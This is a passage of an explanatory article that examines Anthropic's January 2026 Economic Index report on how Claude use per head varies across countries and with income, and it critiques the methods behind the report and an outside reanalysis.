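# Anthropic's January 2026 report on uneven AI use between countries, and its warning about inequality

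## What did the January 2026 report measure?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public datasets on what people use Claude for. Claude is a family of AI models, developed by the American company Anthropic, that write text and computer code on request. In the fourth report, *Economic primitives*, published on 15 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people in richer countries use Claude far more per head than people in poorer ones. The company's head of economics told the *Financial Times* that living standards could diverge if early adopters get the productivity gains. The strength of that warning depends partly on what Anthropic counted and whom it left out.

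Anthropic released the first Claude model in March 2023 and started the Index two years later. The release list in its public dataset (Anthropic, 2025) gives the dates of the first five reports, and another followed in June 2026.

| Published | Use observed in | New in that release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Conversations matched to work tasks |
| 27 March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Finer groupings of what people ask for |
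| 15 September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Countries, US states and business use |
| 15 January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Five "economic primitives" |
| 24 March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | New users compared with experienced ones |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, sampled every day | A survey of users, and the outputs of conversations |

The country comparison therefore began with the September 2025 report, and most of the method in the January report comes from there.

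### Two samples from one week

Anthropic drew two random samples of Claude use from 13 to 20 November 2025. One contains a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat product, across the Free, Pro and Max plans. The other contains a million records from the API, which developers and businesses use to build Claude into their own software. According to Anthropic's summary of the report, most of the sampled conversations ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 had not yet been released.

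Anthropic treats Claude.ai as mostly consumer use and the API as mostly business use. This is consistent with the figures, in which about 74% of API records concerned work, against 46% of Claude.ai conversations. The Claude.ai sample contains whole conversations. API requests carry no information linking them to one another, so each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. The API sample covers only "first-party" traffic, which Anthropic (2026) defined in the June report as traffic routed directly through Anthropic. Neither sample includes requests that reach Claude through another company's service.

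Anthropic's researchers prompted Claude to answer set questions about each of two million transcripts, rather than reading them themselves, and published only totals and averages. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in different occupations. It also labels the conversation as automation (the user hands over a whole task) or augmentation (the user works on the task with Claude, by iterating, learning or asking for a check). The January report added five "economic primitives" to these labels. These are simple measures of how complex the task is, what skills the person and the AI bring to it, whether it is for work, coursework or personal life, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeds.

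These measures come from nine new classifiers, each a set of instructions for Claude. For Claude.ai, the researchers compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts they were allowed to read because users had submitted them as feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. Neither set represents ordinary traffic, and Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy", which means that a conversation with a higher complexity score is probably more complex, but the score should not be treated as exact. The success rate calls for particular caution because Claude is judging its own work.

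The country totals do not depend on any of this labelling. They need a count of conversations and a location for each.

### How the country figures come about

The country figures come only from the Claude.ai sample. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, the API data have no geographic breakdown, so every API figure is a world total.

This omission is larger than it may seem. Neither a bank that runs its customer service on Claude nor a tutoring app built on the API adds to any country's figure, wherever the app's pupils live. The figures also miss some programming. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) noted that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and that coding work was moving there from Claude.ai. If a country's programmers make that move, the country will appear to use Claude less.

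The missing data on API use may matter more to an argument about productivity than the data on chat. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, the September instalment, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) expected automation built into business systems to bring larger productivity gains than individual use. API use may well be even more concentrated in rich countries than chat is, given where software companies are, but the published data cannot settle this.

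The report counts conversations, not people. A thousand people who each open one chat a week count the same as a hundred who each open ten, and a one-line question about the weather counts the same as an afternoon of debugging. Anthropic says its past work found no substantive difference between sampling conversations at random and sampling evenly across users. That is somewhat reassuring about the mix of tasks, but a country's total still combines how many people use Claude with how often they use it, and the two could call for different policies.

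Anthropic determines the location of each conversation from its internet address. It removes traffic that its geolocation provider identifies as coming from a VPN, a service that sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country. It also removes traffic from hosting services and from "anycast" addresses, which servers in several places share. Otherwise, a user in one country could be counted in another. People who use a VPN for privacy or to get round a block are therefore missing from the data, while users of any VPN that the provider fails to recognise can still be counted in the wrong country.

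### The Usage Index

Raw totals mostly reward size, so Appel and colleagues introduced a measure that adjusts for population, the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

> Usage Index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

Working age means 15 to 64, and the population figures come from the World Bank. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. Denmark scored 2.1 in the January report, so people there use Claude at about twice the rate expected from its population alone.

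Suppose a billion working-age people have a million conversations with Claude in a week, or one for every thousand people.

- A small country has 10 million of those people (1%) and 20,000 of the conversations (2%). Its score is 2 ÷ 1 = 2.
- A large country has 200 million people (20%) and 50,000 conversations (5%). Its score is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25.

The large country has two and a half times as many conversations as the small one, but its score is one-eighth as high. The small country has 2 conversations per thousand people, and the large one has 0.25. The index divides a country's use per head by use per head across all the countries counted, which here is 1 conversation per thousand people, so the scores are also 2 and 0.25.

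Looking only at a country's total use of Claude, or only at its use per head, can give the wrong idea. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in the November sample, second only to the United States, but Anthropic's brief on India, built from the same data, ranked it 101st of 116 countries per head. Singapore showed the reverse pattern in Anthropic's August 2025 data, with about 0.6% of world use but a per-head score of 4.57.

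The index is also relative, so a country's score can stay the same while its use grows. If a poor country tripled its use in a year and the rest of the world did too, its share of total use would not change, and neither would its score.

A country's score can fall even when its own use hasn't changed. If the large country in the example doubles its use to 100,000 conversations and use elsewhere stays the same, the world total rises to 1,050,000 and the large country's score rises from 0.25 to about 0.48. The small country's share of the total falls from 2% to about 1.9%, which lowers its score. The index is therefore good for measuring a gap between countries, but it is a poor way to tell whether people in a given country are taking up AI.

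In the August data, India had 7.2% of use and a score of 0.27, which implies that it made up about 27% of the working-age population counted. India's share of the world's working-age people is under a fifth. The most likely explanation is that the count leaves out countries where Claude is not available. If so, a score of 1 is the average for countries where Claude is available, and the average for the whole world would be lower.

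### Who is missing

Countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as China, have no score, and neither do the parts of Ukraine under Russian occupation. Some territories, such as French Guiana and Western Sahara, have their own country codes but no readily available World Bank population figure, so Anthropic cannot compute a score for them even where people use Claude.

Anthropic dropped the Seychelles from all the geographic analysis because much of the traffic it saw from there during the sample week was abusive. The September report had included the islands as an ordinary lower-middle country. Anthropic dropped Wyoming from the comparison of US states for the same reason. Both places have few residents, so a burst of automated or coordinated traffic can outweigh legitimate use. In every country, Anthropic also removes individual conversations that its systems flag as possible safety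 violations.

To protect privacy, Anthropic's system leaves out any cell with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 user accounts. A cell can be a country or a combination, such as one task in one country. Groupings of similar requests need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. For charts that compare countries, Anthropic also requires at least 200 conversations per country, because scores based on fewer are too uncertain.

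The 200-conversation rule is statistically sensible. The usual margin of error on a random count is roughly two divided by the square root of the count, or about 14% for 200 conversations and about 50% for 15. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because a few heavy users can account for a large share of a small country's total.

Among countries of the same size, the 200-conversation minimum drops those that use Claude least from the charts. In a sample of a million, 200 conversations is 0.02% of all use. A country with a score of 2 reaches that with 0.01% of the counted population, while a country with a score of 0.1 needs 0.2%, or twenty times as many people.

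In the August sample, Appel and colleagues found some use in 164 countries and territories and none in 25 others, including Samoa and Tonga. They could not tell whether those 25 had no users or too few for a random sample to catch. The November per-head ranking, which puts India 101st, covers 116 countries. Some of the places missing from the ranking are small, and their absence hardly affects the global picture. The absence of low-use countries is a bigger problem, because they are the countries a study of unequal use most needs to include.

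## Which countries use Claude most, and how closely does use follow income?

The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the most Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's November 2025 sample. Brazil had been third in August, when Appel and colleagues found that Brazil, Japan and South Korea each had 3.7% of world use and the UK had 3.2%. The United States was far ahead that month with 21.6%, and the top five countries together had two-fifths of all conversations.

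The question of inequality, however, turns on use per head.

### The ranking per head

Dividing by population moves small, rich countries to the top. In August, Israel had the highest score on the Usage Index (7.00), followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05), South Korea (3.73) and the United States (3.62). Nineteen of the top twenty were high-income economies. The exception was the country of Georgia, whose score of 2.19 was almost the same as Sweden's.

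Appel and colleagues also sorted countries into quarters by score. Germany scored 1.84, just enough for the top quarter. Countries in the bottom quarter scored at most 0.36, about a fifth of Germany's score, and some scored as low as 0.01.

The text of the January report gives only Denmark's score. Anthropic released the others as data, and Rozumny's *Claude AI Usage by Country* lists 21 of them. A 2026 blog post with the same main title has the same scores for the leading countries and adds a few low ones, including Nigeria's. These figures are second-hand, and the two lists disagree about Madagascar (0.07 in one, 0.13 in the other). India's score of 0.22 passes a simple check, because combined with its 5.8% share of use, it implies that India has about 26% of the working-age people counted, close to the 27% implied by the August figures.

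| Country | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | 4.90 |
| Singapore | 4.57 | 4.19 |
| Australia | 4.10 | 3.27 |
| South Korea | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| United States | 3.62 | 3.69 |
| Canada | 2.91 | 3.15 |
| Switzerland | 2.81 | 3.21 |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| Denmark | 2.31 | 2.1 |
| France | 1.94 | 2.66 |
| Japan | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| India | 0.27 | 0.22 |
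| Nigeria | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Based on the November scores, the average working-age American used Claude about 17 times as much as the average working-age Indian. Brazil (0.70) and Mexico (0.44) also scored below 1, and Tanzania had the lowest score on either list, at 0.03.

The order of the top countries is less stable than the gap between top and bottom. Israel's fall from 7.00 to 4.90 is far too large to be sampling error, because the August sample contained about 10,900 Israeli conversations. Israelis may have used Claude less relative to everyone else, or Anthropic may have filtered out more traffic. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) ranked Singapore first in February 2026, followed by Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia. By July, Anthropic ranked Australia first, with a share of use more than six times its population share, according to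 Tarre's *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (2026).

Australia's rise is hard to interpret because the method changed. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic switched to daily sampling and added conversations from Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out more independently. The February score may not be fully comparable with earlier ones either. Australia's share of world use fell from 1.9% in August to 1.6% in February, yet its score was 4.1 both times. Its share of the world's working-age people can't have shrunk by a sixth in six months, so Anthropic probably changed which countries or conversations it counted.

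Whether a country ranks third or seventh therefore matters little. The difference between a score of 3 and a score of 0.3 is meaningful, and most countries with high scores have higher national incomes than those with low scores.

### The 0.7 elasticity

Anthropic measures the link with income by plotting each country's Usage Index against its GDP per working-age person and fitting a regression, the straight line closest to the points. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, the distance from $1,000 to $10,000 is the same as from $10,000 to $100,000.

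For the August data, Appel and colleagues found this line:

> log(Usage Index) = constant + 0.69 × log(GDP per working-age person)

Anthropic again reported a slope of about 0.7 with the November data. Because both axes are logarithmic, this means that a country with 1% higher GDP per head has, on average, about 0.7% higher Claude use per head. The slope is the same whether use is measured by the Usage Index or by raw use per head.

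For larger differences in income, the percentages don't scale up in a straight line. The rule is:

> ratio of use per head = (ratio of income per head)^0.7

- If one country is twice as rich as another, the line predicts 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times the use per head.
- If it is ten times as rich, the line predicts 10^0.7, or about 5 times the use per head.

Because the elasticity is below 1, the line predicts a smaller gap in Claude use than in income. On that line, a country ten times as rich as another has only five times the use per head, and so half as much use for each dollar of GDP. Predicted use still rises about thirtyfold across the incomes in Appel and colleagues' chart, which run from roughly $1,100 to $160,000 per working-age person.

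Differences in income accounted for about 71% of the variation in countries' (logged) scores in August (R² = 0.709). That share is high for a single variable, and it is the basis for Anthropic's statement that GDP per head explains uneven use well.

Income doesn't account for the other 29%, so a country can still fall far from the line. Israel's November score was more than 160 times Tanzania's, but the line predicts a gap of less than thirty to one, since Israel is not the richest country on the chart and Tanzania is not the poorest. The rest of the gap must come from something other than income, or from error in the data.

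The 200-conversation minimum may also make the slope a little too flat, because it drops low-use countries. The poor countries that remain in the regression are probably heavier users than poor countries in general. The true link with income could therefore be somewhat stronger than 0.7, though the size of this effect can't be determined from the published countries alone.

### Does one slope fit every country?

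Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project argued that fitting a single line to all countries hides too much. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026), Strauss divided 114 countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each.

| Income group | Countries | Elasticity | Predicted use per head if income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
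| Middle | 38 | 0.44 | 1.4 times |
| High | 38 | 0.63 | 1.5 times |
| All together | 114 | 0.69 | 1.6 times |

The slope for all 114 countries matches the one Appel and colleagues found in the August data. In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (21 January 2026), Strauss analysed the November data without the Seychelles and again found a slope of 0.44 for the middle group, now 37 countries. Income accounted for only about 17% of the variation in Claude use among them. Strauss concluded that income is a weak predictor of use in middle-income countries, and that these countries use AI "beyond" what their income predicts. On this view, Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia can raise their use through education, internet access and better English without first getting richer.

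Most of the drop from 71% to 17% is to be expected with a narrower range of incomes, so the 17% is less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds. Similarly, age explains most of the difference in height among children from two to eighteen, but much less among children from nine to eleven. Those children are still growing, but they are so close in age that other differences between them matter more.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Strauss's middle group runs from South Africa, at $9,273 per working-age person, to Poland, at $38,209, a fourfold range compared with nearly 150-fold on the full chart. If countries were spread evenly along the logarithmic income scale, the variance of log income in the middle group would be about 8% of the variance in the whole sample. If the group also had the same slope and the same scatter around the line as the whole sample, R² would fall from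 71% to about 16%. Strauss found 17%. The close match is partly luck, because countries are not spread perfectly evenly, but a figure near 17% is not evidence that the relationship breaks down in the middle group.

A narrower range does not by itself flatten the middle group's slope, but it does make the slope harder to estimate. With 37 countries and an R² of 17%, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 around Strauss's 0.44. That interval includes the slopes for the other two groups and for all countries together. The middle group may have a flatter slope, but the difference could also be due to chance.

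A remark in Strauss's essay supports this. Strauss considered a multilevel model, which estimates a slope for each group and pulls the estimates towards one another when the evidence that they differ is weak, but decided against it because the pulling ("partial pooling") was very strong. Strong pooling usually means there is little evidence that the groups differ.

Strauss used partial pooling for another purpose, to argue that Anthropic is overconfident. According to Strauss, the 95% confidence interval for the single slope is 0.61 to 0.77, but it widens to between 0.33 and 0.74 once the model includes differences between groups. If one country is ten times as rich as another, its use per head would be 4 to 6 times as high under the first interval and 2 to 5.5 times as high under the second.

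The narrow interval is for the slope of the best single line through all these countries. It doesn't limit the slope within each income group, so Strauss's objection that it excludes 0.44, the slope for the middle group, doesn't show that it is wrong. The wide interval is for the typical slope within an income group, and it was bound to be wide because there are only three groups. It is still the better guide for comparing, say, Thailand with Poland, and its width is a fair reason not to apply 0.7 to just any pair of countries.

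Strauss's claim that middle-income countries use Claude more than their income predicts has a more basic problem. A slope describes how use changes from the poorer countries in a group to the richer ones, but not whether the group as a whole uses Claude a lot or a little. If every middle-income country used Claude half as much, the slope would still be 0.44, and they would all fall further below the use their income predicts.

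A country uses Claude more than its income predicts if its residual, the gap between its actual score and the score on the line, is positive. Anthropic compared India's use with its income this way and found its use per head to be about what its income predicts. Strauss gives no average residual for the middle group. If the group sits on the overall line on average, a slope of 0.44 puts its poorest members about a fifth above their predicted use and its richest about a sixth below. "Beyond" would then be true only of the poorer half, and by a modest amount.

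Mexico is an awkward example for Strauss of a country that uses more Claude than its income predicts. Its November score was 0.44, below the 0.48 of Indonesia, a poorer country that Strauss counts among the low-income third. Perhaps Indonesia scored higher because its own use is far above what its income predicts.

Strauss also stresses that much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries. That is true under the usual definitions, but less so for these 38 countries, because China is not in the data and Strauss's method puts India and Indonesia in the low-income group. The group boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Strauss divides a list into equal thirds, and different cuts would give different slopes.

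Strauss wrote that Anthropic should have removed the Seychelles, but Anthropic had already done so in the January report's analysis. It apparently left the country in the public dataset, where Strauss found it, so anyone who reruns the regression from that data has to remove it. Removing it is right because, in a group of 38 countries, one with a score many times higher than any of its peers can tilt the whole regression line.

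The reanalysis supports a useful claim, though a narrower one than its headline. Income is a good guide to the difference in Claude use between Tanzania and Denmark, but a poor one for Brazil and Mexico, whose incomes are closer. Strauss also points out that a low score may only mean that people in a country prefer ChatGPT, and that possibility applies to every country in the ranking.

### Income, or something that comes with it?

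Income doesn't fully explain how much a country uses Claude. By Strauss's estimate, Israel uses it about three times as much as its income predicts, and the Gulf states use it much less than predicted. In August, Appel and colleagues placed Kuwait in the bottom quarter for use per head, alongside Ghana and Rwanda, so a high GDP per head doesn't guarantee heavy use. Removing such outliers changes the overall slope by only about 5%, so the link with income doesn't depend on them.

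Oil is probably part of the explanation for the Gulf, because it raises a country's GDP without creating many of the jobs in which people write code or draft documents. Western Australia, which has a large mining industry, is a similar case. It has the highest output per head of any Australian state, but Anthropic gave it a score of only 0.68 relative to the country as a whole. New South Wales (1.20) and Victoria (1.19) scored highest, with slightly below-average incomes and more people in finance, professional services and technology. Income did not predict use at all across the eight states and territories. Anthropic acknowledges that eight is a very small number, and the Northern Territory's score of 0.12 is based on about 0.1% of the country's conversations.

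Within the United States, a state with 1% higher GDP per head had about 1.8% higher use in August, a steeper rise than between countries. Yet income accounted for less than half of the variation in use between states. Utah's usage score (3.78) was almost level with that of Washington, D.C. (3.82) and well above California's (2.13).

For November, Anthropic looked at jobs instead. A state whose share of workers in computing and mathematical occupations was 1% higher had 0.36% higher use per head, and that share alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states. Use was also higher in states whose overall mix of jobs was closer to the mix of tasks people bring to Claude.

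Income may therefore predict use between countries mainly because rich countries have more office and computing work. Anthropic's researchers write that they do not know whether income and education drive use or are "proxies for other underlying conditions". As an example of how a proxy can mislead, they note that use per head is higher in US states where people write more sophisticated prompts, but that this apparent effect of education disappears once the analysis accounts for GDP and the other measures.

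Appel and colleagues list several conditions that could produce the differences between countries, some of which tend to come with a high income:

- reliable internet connections and access to cloud computing
- a large share of knowledge work in the economy
- government encouragement or regulation of AI
- ties to Silicon Valley and to AI researchers, which make people more likely to hear of Claude
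- public trust in AI

In the January report, Anthropic adds the ability to pay. A regression with income as its only explanatory variable can't separate these factors, because the effect of anything that rises with income is counted as part of income's effect. Strauss's regressions also can't separate the factors Strauss lists (education, English, infrastructure and regulation) because they include none of them, so the variation that income doesn't explain isn't evidence for any particular one.

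AI use is very unlikely to explain why some countries are richer than others, because the first Claude model was less than three years old in November 2025 and the income gap between countries such as Denmark and Nigeria is far older. The remaining difficulty is that rich countries have other conditions in common that could explain their higher use.

The elasticity also comes from comparing different countries in the same week, so one country's use would not necessarily follow the same pattern as its income grew. If Nigeria's income rose by 10%, its use of Claude might rise by 7%, by much more if the growth came from software companies, or hardly at all if it came from oil.

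The elasticity compares countries, not rich and poor people within them. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for just over half of India's Claude use, which Anthropic attributes mainly to the country's established technology workforce. A programmer in Bangalore may use Claude as much as one in Copenhagen, but India's score of 0.22 is an average that includes hundreds of millions of people who have never used it.

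## What do people in richer and poorer countries use Claude for?

In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 35% for personal matters and 19% for coursework. Anthropic found in its January report that the share of conversations for coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head, while the share for personal use was highest in the richest. Indonesia had the highest share of coursework, and Brazil and the Balkans had the highest shares of work.

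India and Australia show the contrast in more detail. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) uses the November sample, and Anthropic's brief on Australia uses the February one. The global mix of uses changed between those months, so each country is compared here with the world average for the same month.

| | World, Nov 2025 | India, Nov 2025 | World, Feb 2026 | Australia, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
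| Work | 46% | 51% | 46% | 46% |
| Coursework | 19% | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| Personal | 35% | 28% | 42% | 47% |
| Hours the average task would take without AI | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| School years needed to understand the average prompt | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

(The world's work share for February is what remains after coursework and personal use.)

In November, Australia had about 15 times as many Claude conversations per working-age person as India. With the shares in the table, that works out at about 5 times as many coursework conversations per person, 13 times as many work conversations and 25 times as many personal ones. The estimate is rough, because it combines Australia's November total with its February mix. Still, it suggests that although coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, people there don't use Claude for it more often than people in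 richer ones.

The coursework share also depends on the school calendar. Worldwide, it fell from 19% to 12% between November and February, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to winter holidays. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the share fell 5 percentage points in countries where schools were in term and 12 points where students were on break. Most Australian universities don't start teaching until late February, so Australia's 7% is probably lower than usual. November is a better month for comparing countries because most of the world's students are in term.

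### Is work a larger share in richer countries?

Anthropic's publications are inconsistent about whether work use is more common in richer or poorer countries. In the January report, Anthropic wrote that both work and personal use are more common in higher-income countries, and in the summary it wrote "much more frequently". But in its brief on India, Anthropic cited the same report as showing that use in poorer countries leans towards work and coursework. In its brief on Australia, Anthropic mentioned only that richer countries have less coursework and more personal use.

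In the January report, Anthropic found no correlation across countries between use per head and the share of use that is for work. This seems at odds with the report's other findings, that work's share rises with income and that use per head rises closely with income.

Both findings can be true if work's share is only weakly correlated with income. Income and use per head have a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of the 71% in the August data). If work's share had a correlation of 0.25 with income, its correlation with use per head could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7, so zero is quite possible. With some 116 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so work's share could easily have a weak but significant correlation with income and no significant correlation with use per head.

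Figures for individual countries also suggest a weak link between income and work use. The highest work shares are in Brazil and the Balkans, which are not among the richest places in the data, and India's share is above the world average while Australia's is not. Coursework makes up a smaller share of use in rich countries, and personal use seems to make up most of the difference.

### The adoption curve and its rivals

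Anthropic explains the pattern with an "adoption curve". The first people to use Claude in a country tend to be students, or technical users with a specific and valuable purpose such as programming. As use spreads, personal use grows because more casual users join and existing users try Claude for other things. According to Anthropic, Microsoft researchers found the same relationship between income and the use of AI for school and leisure, so the pattern is not unique to Claude.

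Anthropic gives two other possible explanations:

- People in poorer countries may be less able to pay for Claude, and the free plan may be good enough for coursework but not for complex work such as software engineering.
- People in richer countries may have more free time and constant internet access, which make non-essential personal use easier.

Age could also contribute. Poorer countries usually have younger populations, so students probably make up a larger share of the people likely to try Claude.

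The adoption curve also implies that personal use should grow over time as new people join, which is roughly what happened. Sign-ups rose around February 2026, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Anthropic found that personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. This supports the idea that later users are more casual, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. For example, a student in Jakarta might well use Claude for recipes and travel plans if a subscription cost less relative to local incomes.

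The evidence that poorer countries concentrate on programming is weaker. Appel and colleagues reported that coding made up over half of use in India in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide, and presented this as typical of countries with low use. But in their chart, differences in use per head explained less than 1% of the variation in coding's share between countries. A link that weak could easily arise by chance (p = 0.385). Of the four task groups they plotted, only office and administrative work showed a statistically significant trend, becoming more common as use per head rose.

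Local industry probably explains more. In November, India had the highest share of software tasks in the world (45%), followed by Vietnam (42%) and Egypt (39%). India is also the world's largest exporter of IT services. Brazil is an emerging market too, but its use is less focused on coding. In August, legal requests were 5 times as common there as in the world as a whole, and translation requests were 6.4 times as common. Appel and colleagues connect the legal requests to the early use of AI in Brazil's courts. The requests most over-represented in the United States concerned cooking, job applications, relationships, travel and health.

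### Handing over tasks or working on them together

Worldwide, augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November and automation 45%. Countries with higher use per head had less automation. People there also gave Claude less autonomy, which Anthropic measures separately on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task, which counts as automation, but Claude has few decisions to make, so its autonomy is low. India's average autonomy score was 3.60, compared with 3.38 worldwide.

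Automation may differ between countries because their users bring Claude different tasks. Appel and colleagues tested this with the August data by calculating the automation share each country would have if its users automated each kind of task at the worldwide rate.

Suppose half of a country's conversations are coding and half are writing, and users worldwide hand over 60% of coding tasks and 40% of writing tasks to Claude. The country's expected automation share is then 50%. If its actual share is 56%, its mix of tasks doesn't explain the extra 6 points.

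Appel and colleagues also removed the part of each country's Usage Index score that its task mix could predict, then compared what was left of the two measures. Each extra point on the index went with about 3 percentage points less automation. For two countries with the same task mix and scores 3 points apart, roughly the gap between the United States and Brazil, this implies a difference of about 9 percentage points in automation. The remaining differences in use per person accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation, which is a fairly strong relationship. The difference is still one of degree, since even in Australia only 54.5% of use counted as augmentation in the June 2026 edition, as Tarre reported.

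Nobody has a well-supported explanation for this. Appel and colleagues suggested that culture or economic conditions might play a part, or that early adopters in every country tend to hand over more. The suggestion about early adopters became less likely in March, when Anthropic reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months handed over whole tasks less often than newer users and iterated more. That is not quite a direct test, because someone in Tanzania who joined last month is a new user but still an early adopter by Tanzanian standards.

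Cost is another possible explanation. The free plan limits how much people can use Claude, which gives them a reason to ask for a finished product in one message rather than discuss a draft over ten. Abuse could also distort some of the figures. When Appel and colleagues investigated Utah's high score, they found signs of coordinated abuse and an unusually high share of fully delegated tasks. Similar traffic could noticeably raise the automation share of a country with only a few hundred conversations in the sample.

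People in high-use countries also bring Claude shorter tasks. Claude estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task without AI. The average was 2.7 hours in Australia in February, compared with 3.3 hours for the average country. In India it was 3.8 hours in November, compared with 3.1 hours worldwide.

India's smaller share of personal use explains only a little of this. Requests for help with everyday life averaged 1.8 hours. If all personal conversations were that short, having fewer of them would raise India's average from 3.1 hours to about 3.2. More coding doesn't explain much either, since software requests averaged 3.3 hours. Indian users must be giving Claude longer tasks of other kinds, or longer versions of the same tasks.

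Indian users brought longer tasks to Claude but spent about 15 minutes with it on the average task, much the same as users elsewhere. Anthropic therefore estimates that Claude sped up their work 15 times, compared with 12 times worldwide. These figures rest on Claude's own estimates of how long the tasks take with and without it. If those are roughly right, the typical conversation saves more time in India than worldwide.

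### Do better prompts get better answers?

Claude estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and the reply in each conversation. The averages for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. Anthropic took this to suggest that the way people prompt Claude "determines how effective it can be", and that people in some countries may get less from Claude because they lack the skills to use it well.

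The correlation doesn't establish this, mainly because reading level doesn't measure quality. If a parent asks in plain words what to do about a child's fever, a plain answer is better than one written for doctors.

The subject of a conversation also affects both numbers. In the June report, Anthropic found that prompts for academic papers took on average more than 16 years of schooling to understand, while prompts for recipes took fewer than 10. A reply about a recipe will normally be simple too, however skilled the user is. A country whose users ask for more academic papers and fewer recipes will therefore have higher averages for both prompts and replies, even if its users are no better at prompting.

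The AI model's design also matters. Anthropic points out that a developer could instruct a model to use language a middle school student understands, whatever the prompt. The correlation would then mostly disappear without any change in users' skills.

Correlations between averages can also be much higher than correlations between individuals, because averaging removes most of the individual variation. This is a minor problem here, since the correlation across single conversations in the June data was still 0.87. Replies were about one school year above the prompts.

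A convincing test of whether sophisticated prompts get better answers would put the same questions to Claude in simple and sophisticated wording, and compare how correct and useful the answers were. The closest thing to a measure of quality in the January report is the success rate, which was lower in countries with more sophisticated prompts.

The likely reason, which Anthropic also gives, is that people in those countries attempt more difficult tasks. Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% of those at college level. It succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday life and 61% of software requests. Highly skilled users can therefore have a low success rate because of the tasks they choose.

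Across US states, success rates were higher where prompts were more sophisticated. Task difficulty may vary less between states than between countries, which would make other differences between states easier to detect. The link between prompts and success was no longer statistically significant after Anthropic adjusted for GDP per head, automation, the mix of work and coursework, task length and several other measures. These other differences probably explain the link, and there is no good evidence that the prompts themselves caused the higher success rates.

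Comparing users who bring the same kind of task gives better evidence that skill matters. In the March report, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 points once the researchers also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. People may get better at using Claude with practice. But those who got poor results may also have quit before six months, in which case the remaining users would be more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

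### How much of their work people think AI can do

Transcripts can't show what share of someone's job AI can do, so Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April 2026. The researchers linked the answers to a sample of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June and left out anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. They were not typical of the public or of workers in general. Only 12% were women, about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, and 23% were managers.

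Respondents estimated the share of their job that AI could handle without any help, choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". People in high-income countries put the share about 10 percentage points lower on average, or about half a band if the bands are equally wide. Most respondents expected the share to grow over the next 12 months, and the growth they expected was essentially unrelated to their country's GDP per head.

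Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to replace a larger share of workers' daily tasks in poorer countries than in richer ones. This would be surprising, because the usual estimates, which are based on occupation, find that richer countries are more exposed to AI. Anthropic cites the International Monetary Fund's point that workers in poorer countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that let AI assist them rather than replace them. It also notes that people in poorer countries hand over more whole tasks to Claude.

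The answers fit that reading, but they are beliefs about AI and could differ for other reasons. People with at least 15 years of work experience also gave a share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. If respondents in poorer countries were younger, differences in experience could explain some of the gap between countries. Claude users in a country like India are also a small group that includes many software workers, so we can learn little from their answers about the farmers, drivers and shopkeepers who make up much of the workforce.

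Respondents in poorer countries were also more worried about job losses, both their own and their colleagues'. Their greater use of automation doesn't seem to explain this, because across the whole survey the people who handed over the most tasks were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

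## Are countries with low use catching up?

The gap between countries with low and high Claude use stayed the same between August and November 2025, then widened slightly by February 2026. Over the same six months, the gap between US states narrowed. In January, Anthropic forecast that use per person would be equal across the US within 2 to 5 years, but two months later it changed that to 5 to 9 years.

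### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Anthropic tracks these gaps with a Lorenz curve, a graph that shows how unevenly something is spread. To draw one, line the countries up from the lowest use per head to the highest and add up their shares one by one. Suppose there are five countries:

| Country | Use per head | Share of the total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 5% |
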